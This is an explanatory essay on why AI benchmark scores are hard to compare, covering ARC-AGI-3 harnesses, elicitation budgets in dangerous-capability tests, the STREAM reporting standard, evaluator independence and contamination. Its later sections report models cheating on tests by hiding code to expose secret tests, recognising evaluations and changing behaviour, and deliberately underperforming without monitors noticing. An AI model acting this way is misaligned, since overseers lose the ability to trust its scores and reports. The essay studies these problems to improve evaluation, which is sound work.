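Its other setting, compaction, matters in long games. When the conversation gets too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary, which omits some detail but can keep the rules the model has discovered. The standard harness instead deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 42 grids, while a person needs about 50 actions for one level of a public game called vc33, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

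With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave a score only for the two settings together, so readers can't tell which one helped more.

OpenAI argued that the standard harness tested an unusual way of using its model. It trains its models to reason before each reply and keep that reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, so customers using those products would rarely encounter a model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move. OpenAI therefore recommended that testers use the same settings as its products. It had an interest in making this argument, and it ran the experiment itself on games that anyone can study, but the mechanism it described is plausible and ARC Prize's later tests supported it.

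The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the record of 30.2% held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is weak because the models played different sets of games at different effort settings. Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its paper, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. Sol ran at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran at high effort because ARC Prize had only a short time to test it, as *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains.

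In reply, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if the company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

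The original test may also have treated the companies unequally. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize may have accessed OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, a seemingly identical harness would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

A harness called Schema shows how much further engineering can go. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe how it gets the model to write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The same OpenAI model then had three very different scores on the public games:

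| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort level to rerun every game on which Sol scored below 80, and kept the better result. Schema also appears to be the kind of harness Chollet wanted to exclude, since its makers could study the public games while building it. But the model's weights were the same in all three rows.

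### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize put Chollet's distinction into practice when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, it reported results from two harnesses. The standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses memory features designed by the model's own maker, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100, included:

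| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and the harness called the model less often. In the standard harness, medium effort cost nearly twice as much as maximum effort and scored 24 points lower.

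Reasoning effort made much less difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. In games Astra solved at the same effort level in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The 99.9% was the best of six adapter runs, one at each effort level. ARC Prize does not repeat runs and average them, and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points. The four adapter scores in the table differ by less than that, so they don't show that high effort is better than maximum. The gaps between the two harnesses are far too large to come from variation between runs.

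Each of the eight runs also cost more than $10,000, the maximum for a single run under ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize had already exceeded this limit with Claude Opus 4.8, and said afterwards that it would set a firm cost limit for each game. It apparently made an exception for Astra. If it stopped other models' runs at a lower cost, their scores came from a smaller budget as well.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web, which published the article, did so too. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about eightfold instead of thirteenfold.

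Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction. The adapter let Astra use what it had learned, but Sol, a weaker model with similar memory settings, reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's experiment, far below 99.9%. The two models were tested on different games, however.

OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to Constantin. The ARC-AGI-3 score seems unchanged, since ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to late November, lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

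### A different leader in each harness

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard harness in November and became the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. It also reports scores for two competitors, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led in the standard harness with 81.2%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. The reason for the difference is unclear, but either score puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

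Fable 5.2 almost certainly has an adapter score too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, far above its standard score, but does not name the harness for any entry. The table's scores for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so Fable 5.2's is probably from an adapter as well. That gives:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
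|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness (81.2% to 70.3%) and trails it by about 2 with the adapters (97.7% to 100%). The smaller gap is worth little more than one game, so another run could close it. Someone who compared Fable 5.2's standard score with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter score would put OpenAI about 19 points ahead, and someone who compared Fable 5.2's adapter score with GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score would put Anthropic about 27 points ahead.

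No fixed correction can convert one column into the other, because the adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's score almost three times as much as Fable 5.2's. The three models' adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely differ, while their standard scores span more than 30 points.

### The case for each harness

The standard harness has the advantage that a company cannot raise its score by writing better memory software for the test. Every model gets the same interface and has to choose for itself what to write down. This suits ARC Prize's original aim of testing models on problems nobody has prepared them for.

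But the same interface can affect models differently. When the harness deletes private reasoning, it hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning much more than one that puts its plans into its visible replies. The standard scores therefore probably depend partly on how well each model takes notes. That is a useful skill, but a reader who sees 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon might think the model cannot work out half of the games.

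ARC Prize's policy says it tries to use the same procedure for humans and AI systems. Human players remember why they made their last move. Retaining a model's reasoning gives it something closer to the memory that every human tester had, so in this respect testing with the adapter is arguably fairer.

The standard harness doesn't completely isolate the model either. ARC Prize acknowledged in its paper that a model could be using tools behind the company's programming interface, where outsiders cannot see them. It also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually move behind that interface. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into its o1 model. Compaction has already moved in the same direction, since OpenAI now offers it as a setting. A rule against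 outside help therefore depends on where each company draws the line between its model and the software around it.

Provider adapters are closer to what customers use, and they show what a model can do when it keeps its own reasoning. But each company designs its own adapter, so a higher score may come from a better model or from better memory software. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning an adapter preserves, though they can read the notes in a standard run.

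In ARC Prize's competition, it can be hard to separate a model's performance from the engineering around it. Entrants work with limited hardware and time and without internet access, but can build whatever harness they like. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open Qwen model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, for nine hours. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, which they could consult after the conversation had grown too long to keep. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this to many choices in designing, training and running the model rather than to any single component. The score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but the comparison is very weak evidence of which model is better.

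ARC Prize says it keeps both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness tests how well a model plays with the same minimal support as its competitors, and the adapter tests how well it plays using its maker's own memory features. ARC Prize promises to report the results separately and label the harness each time. It also publishes the code and replays of the runs so that others can check how a model played.

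It has not applied the labels everywhere. Its *Results* table lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column without naming a harness, so readers can easily repeat the mistaken comparison that spread in the week of Astra's launch.

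## Dangerous-capability tests and the STREAM reporting standard

ARC Prize could publish two scores for GPT-6 Astra and let readers choose between them, but an AI company that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to act on the result. The company may add safeguards, limit access to the model or delay its release, so it needs to know the most help a capable and determined person could get from the model.

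A product benchmark measures how well a model serves ordinary customers. If the score is ten points lower than it would have been with a better harness, the product looks less capable than it is. The same error in a safety test could lead the company to release a model that it should have held back.

A high score earned without cheating shows that a model can do hard tasks, but a low score may reflect a poor prompt, too little time or a refusal to answer rather than a lack of ability. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), an overview of a project to make biological tests comparable, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers adequately elicited the model's performance.

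### How a small budget can hide a capability

Suppose a company will add safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a test of hacking skills, and that each attempt at a task costs $100. These numbers are invented. Model A solves a fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the others. Model B has a one-in-ten chance of solving any task on each attempt. If one success in n attempts is enough, B's expected score is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

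| Budget per task | Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| $300 | 3 | 20% | 27% |
| $1,000 | 10 | 20% | 65% |

At $100, both models are below the threshold, and B looks safer. At $1,000, A's score is the same, but B is well above the threshold. If the company had tested both models only once, at $100 and under identical published settings, it could have compared their scores fairly and still made the wrong decision about B.

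The example assumes that someone can tell which of the ten attempts worked. In cybersecurity, an attacker usually can, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. A person with ten versions of a laboratory procedure would have to test each one, which takes time, materials and skill. Extra attempts therefore probably increase the danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models scored much higher on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when they did more reasoning. It runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, which it describes as a way to get an upper bound. But somebody else could still get higher scores with a better harness or more attempts. OpenAI's report on an earlier model, o3, more accurately called such results a lower bound on what a model might do.

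High scores can also mislead if the model cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Sometimes the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR said the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures gives a fairer measure of programming, but finding a flaw in the test software is a skill that matters for cybersecurity.

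### What STREAM asks companies to disclose

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations commented on it. STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat behind a test, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and the company's conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

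A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. These are the main requirements that affect whether readers can compare two scores:

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools and harness | Much more detail, including limits on time or tokens and settings such as temperature |
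| Model version | Which versions the company tested, and whether they had safeguards | An estimate of how they differ from the released model, if the company did not test that one |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't |
| Scores | Suitable statistics, such as the mean or maximum | The reason for choosing them |
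| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results under important variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics, or the reason for not trying any |
| Human baseline | The participants' number, qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they had | How the testers recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's |

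The budget appears only in the last column, so a report can get half credit for elicitation without including how long the model worked or how many tokens it could use. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing scores near a threshold.

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most useful in most cases. The mean shows what a model typically does, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over several runs and reaches 68.8% in its best one.

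Another invented example illustrates how elicitation can affect scores. The same model's average rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with a better harness, and then to 63.7% when the model gets more time and tokens and its best of five answers counts. Elsewhere in the document, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a test on which a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. With that threshold, the company would clear the model under the first two conditions but not the third.

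To get full credit on thresholds, a company must say which scores would suggest that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test. Another criterion is whether the company states what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. These requirements make it harder to move a threshold quietly after an unwelcome result.

All the information must be in the same report. A company that leaves out the experts' average score gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's original paper gives the score. This means some repetition, but readers do not have to reconstruct a test from several documents.

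### Why STREAM does not prescribe one test

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so McCaslin and colleagues say that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were highly flawed, as long as outsiders had enough information to see the flaws. They warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. They call it version 1 because the science of these tests is still developing. They also did not want to give safety teams much more work than a rigorous test already involves.

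A fixed protocol would also work badly for this purpose, because no single harness gets the best performance from every model. In STREAM's sample text, the testers try part of a benchmark, read the records for accidental failures, and then improve the prompts and tools before the full run. Two companies that both do this well will choose different settings, but their results may be better evidence of each model's limits than results from a fixed protocol.

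Some of those settings are sensitive, since a prompt that gets around safeguards in a test might also work for an attacker. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes publishing high-level findings and public benchmark results, sharing in-depth methods only within trusted networks, and keeping specific vulnerabilities private. STREAM lets a company leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body's judgement, because they can't check the elicitation themselves.

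### Three company reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met by one or more. No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave full details of elicitation, an example question from a test, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

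Individual tests did worse than the combined total. The best-reported test for o3 at least partly met 11 of its 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4's best and 5 of 19 for Gemini's.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the nonprofit SecureBio asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. They ran and reported it differently:

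| Model | Answer format | Labelled confidence interval | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Choose one answer | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Select all correct answers | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choose one answer | Yes | No |

The question format can determine whether a new model seems more capable than the old one. When OpenAI asked for one answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later asked the models to select every correct answer, which is much harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

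The format also affects comparisons with people. The published expert scores come from the harder version, so comparing them with a model's score on the easier version will exaggerate the model's lead.

For most tests, two of the three authors scored each report separately and then settled their differences with the third's help. They also sent the results to the companies for comment. But they were applying a standard they had helped to write, and they looked only at companies that already published more than most. Reports seemed to them to be getting more detailed.

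There is little sign that STREAM has become the usual format since then. In August 2026 NTI was planning its own reporting template with evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, and its overview does not mention STREAM. SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors work, bases its published testing principles on another standard, AEF-1. These omissions are weak evidence, because a company can meet STREAM's reporting criteria without naming it.

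### Virology and cybersecurity tests in 2026

The virology test was still in use when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is less restricted and available only to vetted users. It scored 0.58 on the test, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

Anthropic had just updated its software for running the test, so that newer models could use their reasoning and effort settings. This changed the scores of two earlier models:

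| Model | Old software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 leads by 0.03 with the old software and trails by 0.04 with the new. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for its risk assessment, which is reasonable because all four scores are more than twice the experts' average. The software change would matter to someone using the test to rank the models.

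Anthropic's account of the test would earn only some of STREAM's points. It gives the average score, a 95% confidence interval and the expert baseline, but not the effort level, and it refers readers to earlier system cards for the details. It also leaves unclear which version of the model scored 0.58. According to one passage, all the risk tests used the final version, but according to another, several biology scores came from an earlier version without safety training, because refusals had lowered the results.

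Better elicitation could hardly change the decision for this test, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. As MCNAIR points out in a review of the decision, Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether the model can replace or speed up expert researchers. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. This conclusion depends much more on elicitation because it is about what the model can't do.

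Some of the evidence came from experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (no more useful than textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (like a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic's science fellows found they needed expert knowledge to ask useful questions. The help a model gives therefore depends partly on who is using it, and a few experts cannot establish the most that any user could achieve.

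Anthropic reported more of the test conditions for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It had up to 300 turns per attempt and five attempts per flaw, with safeguards off. Anthropic ran the test twice, for 410 attempts in total. In one run the model could stop at any point, and in the other the harness told it to continue if it stopped early. The second run used a simple form of elicitation, and reporting both lets readers see how much persistence improves the results.

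Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable 5.1, the version on general sale. Its safeguards pass suspected hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its scores would be almost the same as Opus 4.8's. Testing Fable 5.1 would show what an ordinary customer can do while the safeguards hold, but it would reveal very little about what could happen if someone got around them.

Two outside organizations, Irregular and SecureBio, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a setup intended to bring out the model's abilities. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in one set, 7 of 11 long scenarios in another and all 22 medium and hard tasks in a third. Irregular counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once, which suits a safety test because an attacker may need only one success. For biology, SecureBio's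 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both a launch candidate and a version without safeguards, which helps to separate the model's knowledge from the effect of the safeguards on its answers.

These results cannot rank Sol against Mythos 5.1 because the tasks and ways of counting differ, but they can still help each company decide which safeguards a model needs. By September OpenAI had decided this for its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra has reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Once a model has demonstrated this ability, testers don't need a larger budget to establish that it has it.

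### Tests of how a model behaves

Companies also test whether models are honest, refuse dangerous requests and stay within their permissions. These tests are meant to show how a model will normally behave, so testers have no reason to seek the highest possible score. OpenAI runs them at its lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and runs its capability tests at maximum effort. A single standard setting for both would make one set of results less useful.

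The choice of questions can also favour one model, even when every setting is the same. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would get past the safety training of its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this meant those models were bound to do worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. On those prompts, Astra could not simply repeat what it had learned from the same attacker, but the earlier models were still at a disadvantage.

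OpenAI also warns that safety scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and questions. Within three weeks of Astra's release, it updated some of the behaviour tests and added new results in an appendix.

A harder problem is evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, defines as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models take the same test with the same settings, and each misbehaves in 1% of cases. The first never recognises a test, so it also misbehaves 1% of the time in real use. The second recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those, so it must misbehave in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use. It is therefore ten times as likely as the first to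 misbehave in real use, despite having the same score.

OpenAI looks for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. This check catches only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning. A week after release, OpenAI added to the card that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

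More realistic tests may help, because a model is probably less likely to suspect a test when the work looks like an ordinary coding job. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, and Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simulation doesn't show how often either model suspected a test.

A model could also hide its abilities in a dangerous-capability test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, Astra could do so without the monitors catching it. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra does this unprompted. But they do mean that a low score may not be convincing, even when the model had a generous budget and a good harness.

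### What governments ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies that sign it accept that a risk assessment should consider the model and, as far as they can foresee, the software that might include it and the computing resources available when it runs. In practice, these are harnesses and compute budgets. The code also says that the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk, which leaves companies room to decide how much to disclose.

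METR (2025) turned the EU code into a template for companies' safety frameworks. The template has headings for qualified testing teams, adequate resources, rigorous tests, independent outside assessors and reports on each model. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The code is vaguer about outside testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They say testers often get limited model access, information and time.

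NIST, the US standards agency, has issued voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations. Government institutes have also tested models together, as the American and British ones did with OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024.

### Access is not yet evidence

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

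Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for that kind of access. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months, and some of the worst accidents could happen in that period. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by sending questions to the model. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it would benefit if the argument were accepted, but more runs of the final model would not solve either problem.

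METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how much even an experienced tester may depend on the company whose model it is testing. METR had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. But according to the findings it gave Anthropic, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR disclosed this, so readers can see that its conclusion is only partly based on its own measurements.

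Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of such access useful. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), this may be difficult because auditors need definite claims to check, and AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on behaviour tests are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

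This objection is strongest for loss of control. In cybersecurity, an evaluator with enough access can show that a model breaks into a particular system, and can report the harness and budget. Showing that no user could make it do so is much harder. NTI adds that even good reporting cannot show that two methods measure the same thing.

An evaluator's independence also affects how far its findings can be trusted. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The AEF-1 standard is one attempt to set minimum conditions for independence. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, chooses its own methods, discloses its funding and the model versions it tested, and does not let companies remove unfavourable results from its reports.

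Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 still leaves large gaps. It does not catch some conflicts of interest, such as a pending job offer from the company under test, and it cannot remove the pressure on an evaluator who wants access to the next model. For example, SecureBio can publish a critical report on one model, but it still needs the company's permission to test the next one before release.

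## Which parts of the photographic solution carry over to AI evaluations

Unlike SecureBio, the meter maker Weston needed nobody's permission to run its tests. Film was easier to test in other ways too, so only parts of the photographic solution carry over to AI. The table compares the two cases by what testers disclosed, which test conditions they fixed, and whether people agreed on what the resulting number was for.

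| Case | Conditions disclosed | Conditions fixed | Agreed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film speeds before 1934 | Rarely | No | No |
| ISO film speed, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Least light for an excellent print |
| Shutter and aperture markings | Yes | Yes, within tolerances | Light reaching the film |
| Pushed film and digital cameras | Mostly | In part | No |
| Coding scores, September 2026 | In part | No | No |
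| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mostly | Computer, time limit and tasks, but not harness or effort | In part |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mostly | Two harnesses | A different one for each harness |
| Dangerous-capability tests | In part | No | The most help a model could give |

Only two of these cases, ISO film speed and camera markings, let photographers compare numbers from rival manufacturers with some confidence. They are also the only two where people had disclosed the conditions, fixed them and agreed on a purpose. AI companies could take the same three steps, but they would still lack several things that film testers had, including a common unit.

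### No exchange rate for tokens

A one-stop change has the same effect on a photograph's brightness whether it comes from the shutter, the aperture or the film. AI testers have no such common unit. To correct for different budgets, they would need to know how many extra tokens raise a score as much as one extra attempt at a task, or a better harness.

The best evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They used one simple harness, allowed far more tokens than usual and let the models submit answers repeatedly. If tokens worked like light, each doubling of the budget would have a similar effect everywhere. The last column below divides the average gain by the number of doublings:

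| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

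The gain from a doubling was about a hundred times as large on FrontierMath as on HealthBench. The figures are rough, because the FrontierMath test had only 12 tasks and the gains varied widely between models, but no plausible error would make the five rates equal.

The trade-off between tokens per attempt and number of attempts varies just as much. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, keeping total tokens the same and counting one success as enough. On HealthBench, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, and it helped once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and it didn't help until the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens. For three of the six models, ten short attempts at FrontierMath did worse than one long one.

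Reciprocity fails for film too, but the film standards could specify a range of exposure times in which it held well enough. For AI models, the rate depends on the benchmark, the model and the size of the budget, so testers have no similar range to specify.

### When score-by-budget curves cross

On some tasks, scores rise with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports this pattern for seven models that attacked two simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance did not level off within that range.

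Long tasks probably explain part of this. AISI found that the computing an AI agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Each increase in the token budget therefore makes it possible to finish longer tasks that a smaller budget would cut off.

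Suppose two models both follow this pattern, but at different rates. In this invented example, model A scores 40% with a budget of $1 per task and gains 2 points with each doubling, while model B scores 25% and gains 5:

| Budget per task | Doublings from $1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 40% | 25% |
| $8 | 3 | 46% | 40% |
| $32 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| $128 | 7 | 54% | 60% |

A leads at budgets below $32 and B leads above that. A committee's choice of standard budget would therefore decide which model ranked first, with A ahead at $8 and B ahead at $128. More careful testing would not change this, because all eight scores are correct.

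Real models also change rank when the spending limit changes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bookkeeping tasks with four spending limits. At $1 per task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8%. At $50, Fable 5 led by 55.2% to 51.9%. Fable 5's tokens are expensive, so $1 bought very few, and it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. At the $50 limit, it spent an average of $32.36 per attempt, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark. A firm with thousands of routine invoices and a firm with one difficult year-end close could reasonably choose different models.

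Dollar and token budgets are also different conditions. A dollar limit takes price into account, which suits a buyer, while a token limit gives an expensive model as many tokens as a cheap one. The choice of harness also affects scores, and neither kind of budget controls for it. When Benchek and colleagues switched to a second harness, scores rose by 1.2 points on average, but xAI's Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points and Muse Spark lost 2.8.

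The curves don't always rise, either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that gained almost nothing on a hacking benchmark from a much larger token budget. In *Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 31.6 with 32,000 tokens of input, 33.0 with 256,000 and 31.7 with a million. A tester therefore can't assume that the largest affordable budget will produce a model's best score.

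### Light cannot be memorised

ISO could publish every detail of its film test, down to a tenth of a gram of chemical, without making the test easier. A manufacturer that knew the exact exposures still had to make a film that responded to them. But an AI company that trains a model on a benchmark's tasks and answers can raise the score without making the model better at anything else. This can happen by accident, because companies train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, which may include the benchmark.

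In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* withdrew SWE-bench Verified as a measure of the leading models. OpenAI had released this set of 500 software repairs, all from public projects, in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes.

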